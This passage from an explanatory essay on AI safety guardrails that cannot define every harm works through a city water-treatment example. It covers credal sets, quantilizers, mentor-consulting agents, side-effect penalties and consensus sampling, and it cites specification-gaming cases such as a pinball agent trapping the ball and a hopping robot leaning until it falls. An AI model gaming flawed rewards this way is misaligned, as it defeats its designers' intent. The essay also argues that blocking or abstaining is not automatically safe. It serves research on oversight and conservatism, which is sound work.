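"Doing nothing" also needs a definition, as the default does in formal accounts of harm. It could mean switching off the AI, keeping today's chemicals, or returning to the treatment the city used before the AI. The comparison also can't detect a harm that every interpretation leaves out. In the original example, all three interpretations put Plan B's risk at 3% or less, so none can show an increase above 5%.

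### Hypotheses that leave some questions open

The exact bound requires a hypothesis that gives the correct probability for everything the system observes. Few real theories are meant to do this. A theory of corrosion, for example, predicts what happens to lead pipes but not how much it will rain next week.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, explains why it is difficult to drop the requirement that the truth be among a learner's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner can treat its hypotheses as experts and weight each by how accurately it has predicted so far. Limits on the learner's prediction errors then hold even if none of the hypotheses is right. But existing proofs that such a learner chooses good actions assume that one of them is.

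Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy, aims to derive guarantees about actions from hypotheses that describe only part of the world. It builds on the older idea of a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions that represents what someone believes. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.) *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the idea with balls drawn from urns. If half the balls in an urn are red, the chance of drawing red is 50%. If the proportion is unknown, a Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour also gives 50%, yet people systematically treat the two urns differently. A credal set can represent the difference by giving the unknown urn a range of probabilities, such as 0 to 1.

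A cautious agent then judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses this kind of worst case, and notes that infra-Bayesian hypotheses contain an offset term as well as probabilities. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the agent has to learn the right credal set.

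This helps a guardrail handle errors about the world. A hypothesis that puts the share of tap samples with lead between 50% and 80% can be right even if its chemistry is too rough to give an exact figure. The earlier hypothesis that counted lead as harm dropped out of the set because it predicted 60% when the true share was 70%, and it could have stayed if it had predicted a range like this one.

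Applied to the meaning of harm, a partial hypothesis could sort outcomes into harmful, harmless and undecided. A cautious guardrail has to treat the undecided outcomes as harmful, so

$$P(\text{real harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harmful}) + P(\text{undecided}),$$

provided that every outcome it labels harmless really is harmless. Suppose the city labels water harmless if its chemistry stays within the range that it has supplied for decades, and leaves everything else undecided. If Plan A has a 97% chance of staying within that range, its bound is 3% and it passes. Plan B makes the water more corrosive than it has ever been, so its bound is close to 1 and the guardrail blocks it, even if nobody has thought of lead.

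This is probably the most promising of the middle ways, because the designers no longer have to describe every harm. But it would also block a new treatment that removed lead from the water. It also still needs one-sided coverage, since the designers have to be right about what is harmless. If the city has supplied slightly leaded water for decades, its familiar range includes a harm it was supposed to exclude.

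A guardrail that leaves too much undecided can't learn. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) discusses this objection to credal sets. If the set contains every possible distribution, then even after 1,000 clean samples it includes one that makes the next sample contaminated for certain. The paper recommends sets that begin close to total ignorance but can still learn. In a standard example of such a set, the probability of contamination starts anywhere between 0 and 1, and after $k$ contaminated samples out of $n$ it lies between

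$$\frac{k}{n+2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+2}{n+2}.$$

After 1,000 clean samples, the upper limit is about 0.2%. The limit falls because we can tell from each sample whether the water was contaminated. If we have no way to tell whether an outcome was harmful, $n$ stays at zero and the upper limit stays at 1.

### Fearing that every model is wrong

Some economists have designed decision rules for people who suspect that none of their models is correct. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, justify one that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had proposed. The decision maker lists a set $Q$ of serious models but also considers every other probability distribution $p$, with a penalty for being far from the list. The value of a plan $f$ is

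$$V(f) = \min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big\},$$

where $u(f)$ is how good the outcome is and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A low $\lambda$ makes distant distributions cheap to consider, so it represents a greater fear that the models are wrong. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the rule becomes the ordinary worst case over the listed models.

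Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the unlisted distributions as a "protective belt" around the list. This sounds like exactly what a guardrail with a missing interpretation needs. But they also show that the decision maker can calculate the value from the listed models alone:

$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q}\; -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big].$$

Suppose harm either happens, at a cost of 1, or doesn't. If $h$ is the highest probability of harm that any listed model gives, the formula becomes

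$$-V = \lambda \log\big(1 + h\,(e^{1/\lambda} - 1)\big).$$

The right-hand side always rises with $h$ and depends on nothing else about the plan, so the rule ranks plans in the same order as the conservative bound. The figures for the city, with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, are as follows.

| Plan | Conservative bound | Adjusted figure, $-V$ | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine dosing change | 2% | 6.0% | 1% |
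| B: slow lead leaching | 3% | 8.8% | 70% |
| C: immediate poisoning | at least 40% | at least 63% | at least 40% |

Applying the 5% threshold to the adjusted figure has the same effect as lowering the original threshold to about 1.6%. This blocks Plan B, but it also blocks Plan A. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the adjusted figure approaches 1 for every plan with nonzero risk.

However wide the belt is, it can't include the missing meaning of harm. The penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under every listed model, and "lead builds up slowly and this is harmful" has zero probability under all three of the city's interpretations. A wide enough belt could contain a distribution that gives Plan B a 70% risk of the harms already on the list, but a belt that wide would also allow a risk of about 64% for Plan A.

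Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove a related property for bets, which have only a good and a bad result. If one bet is at least as likely to succeed as another under every listed model, the rule ranks it at least as high, however much the decision maker fears misspecification. So if Plan B is safer than some harmless alternative under all the city's interpretations, the rule also ranks Plan B as safer.

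Despite this, the rule serves its intended purpose, which is to protect against small errors in a model's probabilities. It can also change the ranking of options when outcomes vary in severity. For example, it favours a certain loss of 10 over a 10% chance of losing 100, because a small error in the probability changes the expected loss less when the loss is 10.

The rule relies in part on an assumption called Caution, which says that the decision maker chooses a sure outcome over an uncertain one unless there is a clear reason not to. A guardrail that treats blocking as the safe response relies on a similar assumption, but blocking a plan may also have an uncertain outcome.

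### The precautionary principle

Lawyers have argued for decades about a similar problem with the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak versions, under which a lack of conclusive evidence is no reason to leave a serious danger unregulated. Sunstein rejects the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein argues that this version "leads in no direction at all" because it forbids every course of action, including inaction.

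Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in drinking water. The United States was considering lowering its limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would lead people to give up the public supply and use private wells, some of which had much more arsenic. Since either limit might lead to deaths, a principle that forbids every possible risk would forbid both.

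Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks, particularly those of doing nothing and those posed by nature. A conservative guardrail can look workable for the same reason. If a missed improvement isn't a harm under any interpretation in its set, blocking a plan always appears safe.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle assigns the burden of proof. It presumes that the government should regulate a serious threat, but the company responsible can rebut this by showing that the risk is acceptable. Drug approval in the United States already works this way and hasn't paralysed medicine. Regulators can also use warnings, limits on location or partial bans. They needn't give a speculative side effect of regulation, such as people switching to private wells,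 the same weight as a documented danger. Sachs doubts that anyone could estimate how many people would switch.

This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, and some of it applies to guardrails. The city could try a new treatment in one district instead of blocking it everywhere. But a burden of proof works only if evidence could meet it. The city can produce evidence that a dosing change won't make anyone ill, but not against the view that any chemical change is harmful in itself, so somebody has to decide to reject that view. Ignoring speculative harms is also dangerous when coverage is the concern. The effects of small amounts of lead on children were speculative until someone documented them.

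The philosopher Daniel Steel offers another defence in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He builds each version of the principle from a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. Each version must be consistent, meaning it can't also recommend against its own precaution. For example, a version that concerns only catastrophes can recommend a carbon tax because climate change could severely harm many millions of people. Steel cites an estimate that an effective tax would cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which isn't an economic catastrophe. In a review of the book, Neil Manson objects that Steel never clarifies what "catastrophic" means or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

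A guardrail's designers could use Steel's test to avoid a vacuous bound by choosing only interpretations under which at least one option is acceptable. But the right interpretation may fail the test. Suppose the city's pipes leach lead with every available treatment, and digging them up would release even more for several years. An interpretation that counts lead poisoning as harm then rules out every option, including the precaution of replacing the pipes. The city has to find out which option will poison the fewest people, and a guardrail that only accepts or rejects plans can't help with that.

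## Safeguards that do not need to name the harm

A designer who expects the set of interpretations to be incomplete can add safeguards that work without a definition of harm. Most of them keep the AI close to something people already trust, such as the plans experienced engineers would propose or the treatment a city already uses. The set then no longer has to include the right interpretation of harm, but the trusted plans or practices have to be as safe as people think they are.

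### Picking at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a milder alternative to an optimizer, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution $D$, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that an experienced engineer would propose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by value, keeps the best fraction $q$, and draws one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. When $q$ is 1, it imitates the engineer, and as $q$ approaches 0, it becomes an optimizer that considers only plans the engineer might propose.

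Dropping the other plans makes each remaining one at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $Q$ be the quantilizer's distribution and $h(a)$ the harm that plan $a$ does, which can't be negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h].$$

If the engineers' own plans have an average risk of harm of 0.0001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 0.01. The derivation doesn't depend on what $h$ measures, so the same limit of 100 times the engineers' level holds for acute poisoning, for lead poisoning and for harms that nobody has described. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizing is the best of the strategies that limit harm in this way.

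In the water example, suppose the engineers would propose Plan B once in 10,000 tries. An optimizer that found Plan B would always choose it over Plan A. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 would choose it at most 1% of the time. Since Plan B has a real risk of 70%, Plan B would add at most 0.7 percentage points to the total risk.

The city can also use its guardrail. If the guardrail rejects the quantilizer's choice and the city then keeps its present treatment, no plan becomes more likely. But if the quantilizer keeps drawing until a plan passes, and only a tenth of the best plans pass, each plan that passes becomes ten times as likely, and the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

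The safeguard now depends on trusting the engineers rather than on covering every harm. As *When to use quantilization* puts it, teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That trust can be misplaced without anyone noticing. If nobody measures lead, the engineers may choose corrosive treatments 5% of the time because they are cheap. If these are also the cheapest plans, the best 1% will contain nothing else, and the quantilizer will choose a corrosive treatment every time.

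*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, but also asks where trusted distributions come from. One answer is to train an AI to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that a powerful optimizer can exploit such an imitator's uncertainty. If the imitator has seen too little to rule out a strange action, it gives that action some probability, even if the person would never take it. If it gives plans like Plan B a probability of 1% when the true figure is 0.01%, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 might choose nothing else. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person gives it. Such an imitator sometimes chooses no action, so people may have to keep supervising it.

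### What quantilizing costs

A designer who measures net effects can easily violate the requirement that $h$ can't be negative. Suppose half the engineers' plans improve residents' health by one unit and the other half damage it by one unit. The average effect is zero, so the limit is also zero. But if the damaging plans are cheaper, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.5 picks only those. The designer has to count the damage alone, which gives a baseline of 0.5 and a limit of 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if the unstated part of what people want can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

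Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In another, a hopping robot received a reward for leaning forward, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimizer on all three tasks. They were substantially better than imitation only on the hopping task with a $q$ of 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizing would help.

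A smaller $q$ allows better plans but weakens the limit. Repeated decisions weaken it too, as the table shows for engineers with a baseline risk of 0.0001 per decision.

| $q$ | Limit for one decision | Limit for ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last column assumes that each decision does harm on its own. If harm comes from a combination of decisions, the factor $1/q$ applies once per decision, so ten decisions can multiply the risk by $1/q^{10}$. Suppose the engineers are equally likely each year to leave the dose of an anti-corrosion chemical alone or to reduce it slightly, and lead leaches only after ten reductions in a row. Over ten years, the engineers have a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing a leak of lead into the water. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.5 reduces the dose every year because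 that is cheaper, so it is certain to cause one.

The city can avoid this by quantilizing over whole ten-year plans. The limit is then twice the engineers' risk, or 1 in 512, but the city needs a trusted distribution over ten-year plans, which is harder to get. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of actions under an assumption about how harm arises at different steps. It also gives an efficient algorithm, so the extra computation may not be a serious obstacle.

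The loss of performance may be more serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how hard an AI optimizes restricts all of its planning, useful or not, and is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. It also describes a method that trains an AI only on short-term results and people's approval of each step. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that this method can prevent cheating that takes several steps to produce a benefit. It would be less useful against Plan B, which saves money as soon as the treatment changes.

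### Never being the first

A designer can also have the AI hand unfamiliar decisions to a mentor, such as a human expert. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that does this and prove that it will probably not cause any unprecedented event within a broad class.

The agent keeps a posterior over models of the world. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight, such as 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It hands the decision to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, and sometimes also if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

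The proof relies on an ingenious pair of models. Let $E$ be any event that hasn't happened yet, and let $\mu$ be the true model of the world. The set also contains a doctored model, $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. While $E$ has never happened, no data can favour one model over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps consulting $\mu_E$. It then sees a worst case of zero in any policy that causes $E$ immediately, so it chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

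$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior of the true model.

The designer doesn't have to know which event is dangerous. If $E$ is "the water becomes more corrosive than ever before", a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not adopt Plan B on its own, even though it has no concept of lead poisoning. Cohen and Hutter point out that the theorem even covers catastrophes that nobody can recognise immediately.

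The theorem still assumes that the set contains the true model of the world, so the guarantee depends on correct predictions even though it doesn't require the right meaning of harm. A program must also be able to detect $E$ from the agent's actions and observations within the allowed computing time. Complicated events require extreme pessimism. For example, if describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, $c_E$ is about one in a million. If the true model has a prior of 0.1, $\beta$ then has to be within about five billionths of 1 to keep the chance of failure below 5%.

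The protection ends once there is a precedent. If the city used a corrosive treatment for ten years before anyone measured lead, and the agent's data include those years, Plan B may not be new. The agent also avoids causing good events that have never happened, such as the first treatment to remove lead from the water, unless the mentor causes them first.

Despite this caution, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the results put no limit on how long any of this takes, and nobody could run the general version of the agent on a real computer.

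In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor chooses the action rather than only approving it. This matters because, they warn, mentors may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. An engineer might never think of Plan B but might well approve it after seeing the savings.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity instead of a set of world models. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the chance of avoiding it at every step. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

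The agent never learns these chances. It learns only what the mentor would do, so the guarantee holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies the paper's assumptions. The main one is local generalization, which means that advice for one situation also works nearly as well in similar ones:

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $\mu(x, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's rule for choosing actions, and $L$ limits how quickly advice gets worse as situations become less alike.

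Plaut and colleagues first prove that this assumption is not enough. If an agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of cases, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if its mentor never causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the agent cannot infer the mentor's choice in one region from the choices in others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up to near-certain catastrophe.

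The outlook is better if the mentor's rule belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary learning methods. The agent then keeps a weight for each candidate rule and checks with the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. Both its regret and the share of decisions on which it asks for help then approach zero. With $n$ features describing each situation, the limit on regret is proportional to

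$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\,\log T$$

after $T$ decisions. This can be very slow. With ten features, the expression keeps rising until $T$ reaches about 1.3 billion, and only then starts to fall. Since it is an upper limit, a real agent might do much better, but a city that makes a few dozen treatment decisions a year can't rely on the formula.

The 2024 model leaves out how an action changes later situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to worlds where actions have lasting effects and some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average shortfall in reward and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. The researchers believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes world where it cannot start again.

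In the city, a missing harm could return through the similarity assumption. Suppose the engineers approve a slightly corrosive treatment for a new district with plastic pipes. An older district has the same population, water source and costs, but its pipes are lead. If the features leave out pipe material, the two districts look identical to the agent, so it uses the treatment in the old district without asking. If somebody includes pipe material, or even the age of the buildings, the agent can see that the old district is different and ask. This requires less than coverage because nobody has to know why the difference matters, but somebody still has to record the difference.

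The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists. But a mentor from before anyone measured lead would have seemed almost always safe, even if they exposed people to it.

### Learning from examples of what is safe

For new situations, a mentor's past choices can also serve as examples of what to allow. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with an AI that must make a burrito that is safe to eat. A programmer shows it five burritos and five other things. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates them, that rule probably doesn't mention poison, because none of the examples were poisonous. The programmer could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the AI might then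 use ricin, or a radioactive isotope if ricin were ruled out too.

The article proposes learning a simple rule that also accepts as few things as possible. Suppose the examples of a concept are 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the counterexamples are 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these, but so does the more conservative "prime numbers between 3 and 19". A conservative burrito rule would stay close to the five originals, none of which contained poison. The programmer would then only have to provide good burritos instead of imagining every poison. The rule must apply to the burritos themselves, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

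Plans can be conservative too. An AI that makes a burrito by buying ingredients from a shop and cooking them is less likely to produce something strange than one that builds it with nanomachines. If an unusual step seems necessary, the AI could flag it for a person to check.

If no example contains poison, a rule that ignores poison makes no mistakes on the examples, so even an enormous penalty for wrongly accepting something would never apply to it. One commenter thought the proposal might amount to an ordinary classifier with such a penalty, and suggested that any real difference would come from detecting ambiguity. In one approach, a learner must either answer correctly or decline to answer.

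Christiano's doubts about putting constraints on a maximizer also apply here. Arbital acknowledges that strong optimization could find a loophole in the definition of "conservative", and that even a simple and conservative concept might include dangerous cases. The examples can also share an unnoticed fault. If all five burritos contain a little lead from the same tin, the narrowest simple rule that fits them may require lead.

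### Extending a concept to new cases

A strictly conservative concept can't help when a new situation is unlike all the examples. Armstrong's concept extrapolation is meant for such cases. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes training an AI on photographs of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it later sees unlabelled pictures where the face and the word don't match, it should produce both candidate meanings of "happy" so that people can choose the one they meant.

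Pictures contain far more than two features. Armstrong points out that a handwritten zero has hundreds of small curves, any of which could identify it. The unlabelled pictures show which features occur separately, and so which candidates are worth considering. A guardrail could add these candidates to its set of interpretations.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that their agent solved a standard test of this skill. The test is a video game in which the coin is always at the far right in the training levels, so an agent can't tell whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right. Their agent extended the goal correctly when the coin was elsewhere. But this is a simplified test with a clear right answer. Armstrong said in the interview that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or must fail. It can succeed or fail in toy examples, and it fails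 when there are too many candidates and the consequences of a wrong choice are too serious.

### Penalties for side effects

Another way to avoid describing harm is to penalize an AI for changing too much. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes one such method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes actions that change how well the AI could achieve a range of other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, makes any goal that needs an intact vase harder to achieve.

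*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes out the method. The designer provides $N$ auxiliary goals and a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the AI could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

and the AI maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},$$

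where $R$ is its ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One natural choice for the scale is the total the AI could achieve on the auxiliary goals after the baseline action. The penalty counts increases as well as decreases, partly so that the AI has no reason to protect particular abilities.

The auxiliary goals needn't describe anything that people care about. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single randomly generated goal in game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules make patterns of cells grow and change. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. They call it surprising that preserving the agent's ability to achieve one random goal also preserved its ability to do what the designers really wanted.

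In those games, damage is a change to a grid of cells, and the agent observes the cells around it. The city's AI might observe only costs, flows and the water leaving the plant. No goal based on those observations would depend on the lead in children's blood. The AI could also return to the old treatment at any time. Plan B would therefore hardly change its ability to achieve such goals, and the penalty would be close to zero.

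Choosing what to measure therefore brings back a weaker form of the coverage problem. At least one auxiliary goal has to depend on something that the harm changes, even though none has to define harm.

One such goal may not be enough, because the penalty adds up the changes across all goals. Suppose the AI can achieve a value of 8 on each of ten goals, and Plan B halves only one of them. The scaled penalty is 4/80, or 0.05. Plan B is worth 20 more than Plan A, so if Plan A changes nothing, $\lambda$ has to exceed 400 before the AI prefers it. With 100 goals and the same single change, $\lambda$ has to exceed 4,000. Each irrelevant goal makes the scaled penalty smaller, whereas a conservative bound needs only one right interpretation to block a plan.

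The baseline and the measure of change also matter. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that a penalty based only on whether the AI can get back to its starting state ignores the size of the damage. Once the AI has broken one vase beyond repair, breaking more adds no further penalty. AUP avoids this problem and two other bad incentives if the AI compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The paper doesn't claim to have solved the problem of side effects, since there may be bad incentives that nobody has considered.

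### Declining to act

An AI system can also abstain instead of choosing an answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a method that combines several AI models and abstains when they agree too little. The method doesn't require anyone to define a harmful answer or know which models are safe.

Suppose there are $k$ models, and $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts that answer with probability

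$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest } p_i(y)}{\text{average of all } k \text{ values } p_i(y)}.$$

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it abstains. The denominator is the chance of drawing $y$ in the first place. The chance of drawing and accepting $y$ in one round is therefore just the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the $s$ safest models. Adding up the rounds gives

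$$P(\text{harmful answer}) \;\le\; R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}.$$

For example, the city could ask five models for a treatment plan, with $s = 3$ and $R = 10$. If three of the models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing a harmful plan, the combination has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a harmful plan, even if the other two models always propose Plan B.

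This approach replaces coverage with the assumption that at least $s$ of the models are safe. If all five were trained on texts that overlook slow lead poisoning, they may all give Plan B a high probability, and the algorithm will readily accept it. The reward models that all gave lists higher scores show how easily this can happen. The opposite problem arises when safe models propose such different plans that no plan is likely under at least three of the five models. The algorithm will then nearly always abstain.

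*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. After $R$ rejections, it abstains with probability 1/2. Otherwise it returns one of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. The limit above doesn't cover these extra answers, so their safety needs a separate argument.

Abstaining isn't free of risk, because something still happens to the water. Let $c$ be the limit on harm from the plans the system returns, $r$ the probability that it abstains, and $h_0$ the probability of harm when it does. Then

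$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; c + r\,h_0.$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.1% and the system abstains 40% of the time, leaving the city's present treatment in place. If that treatment has a 1% risk, the total risk is at most 0.5%. If it is already leaching lead and has a 70% risk, the limit is 28.1%, nearly all of it from abstaining. A more cautious system would then make things worse, because it would leave the present treatment in place more often.

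The city therefore has to check its default as carefully as any new plan, for example by sampling water at the tap and testing residents' blood before it installs the AI. It may also need different defaults at different times, because keeping yesterday's chemical doses is usually reasonable, but not after a spill upstream has changed the incoming water. Calling an engineer works only if one can respond in time, and Bob in the self-driving car may not have been able to.
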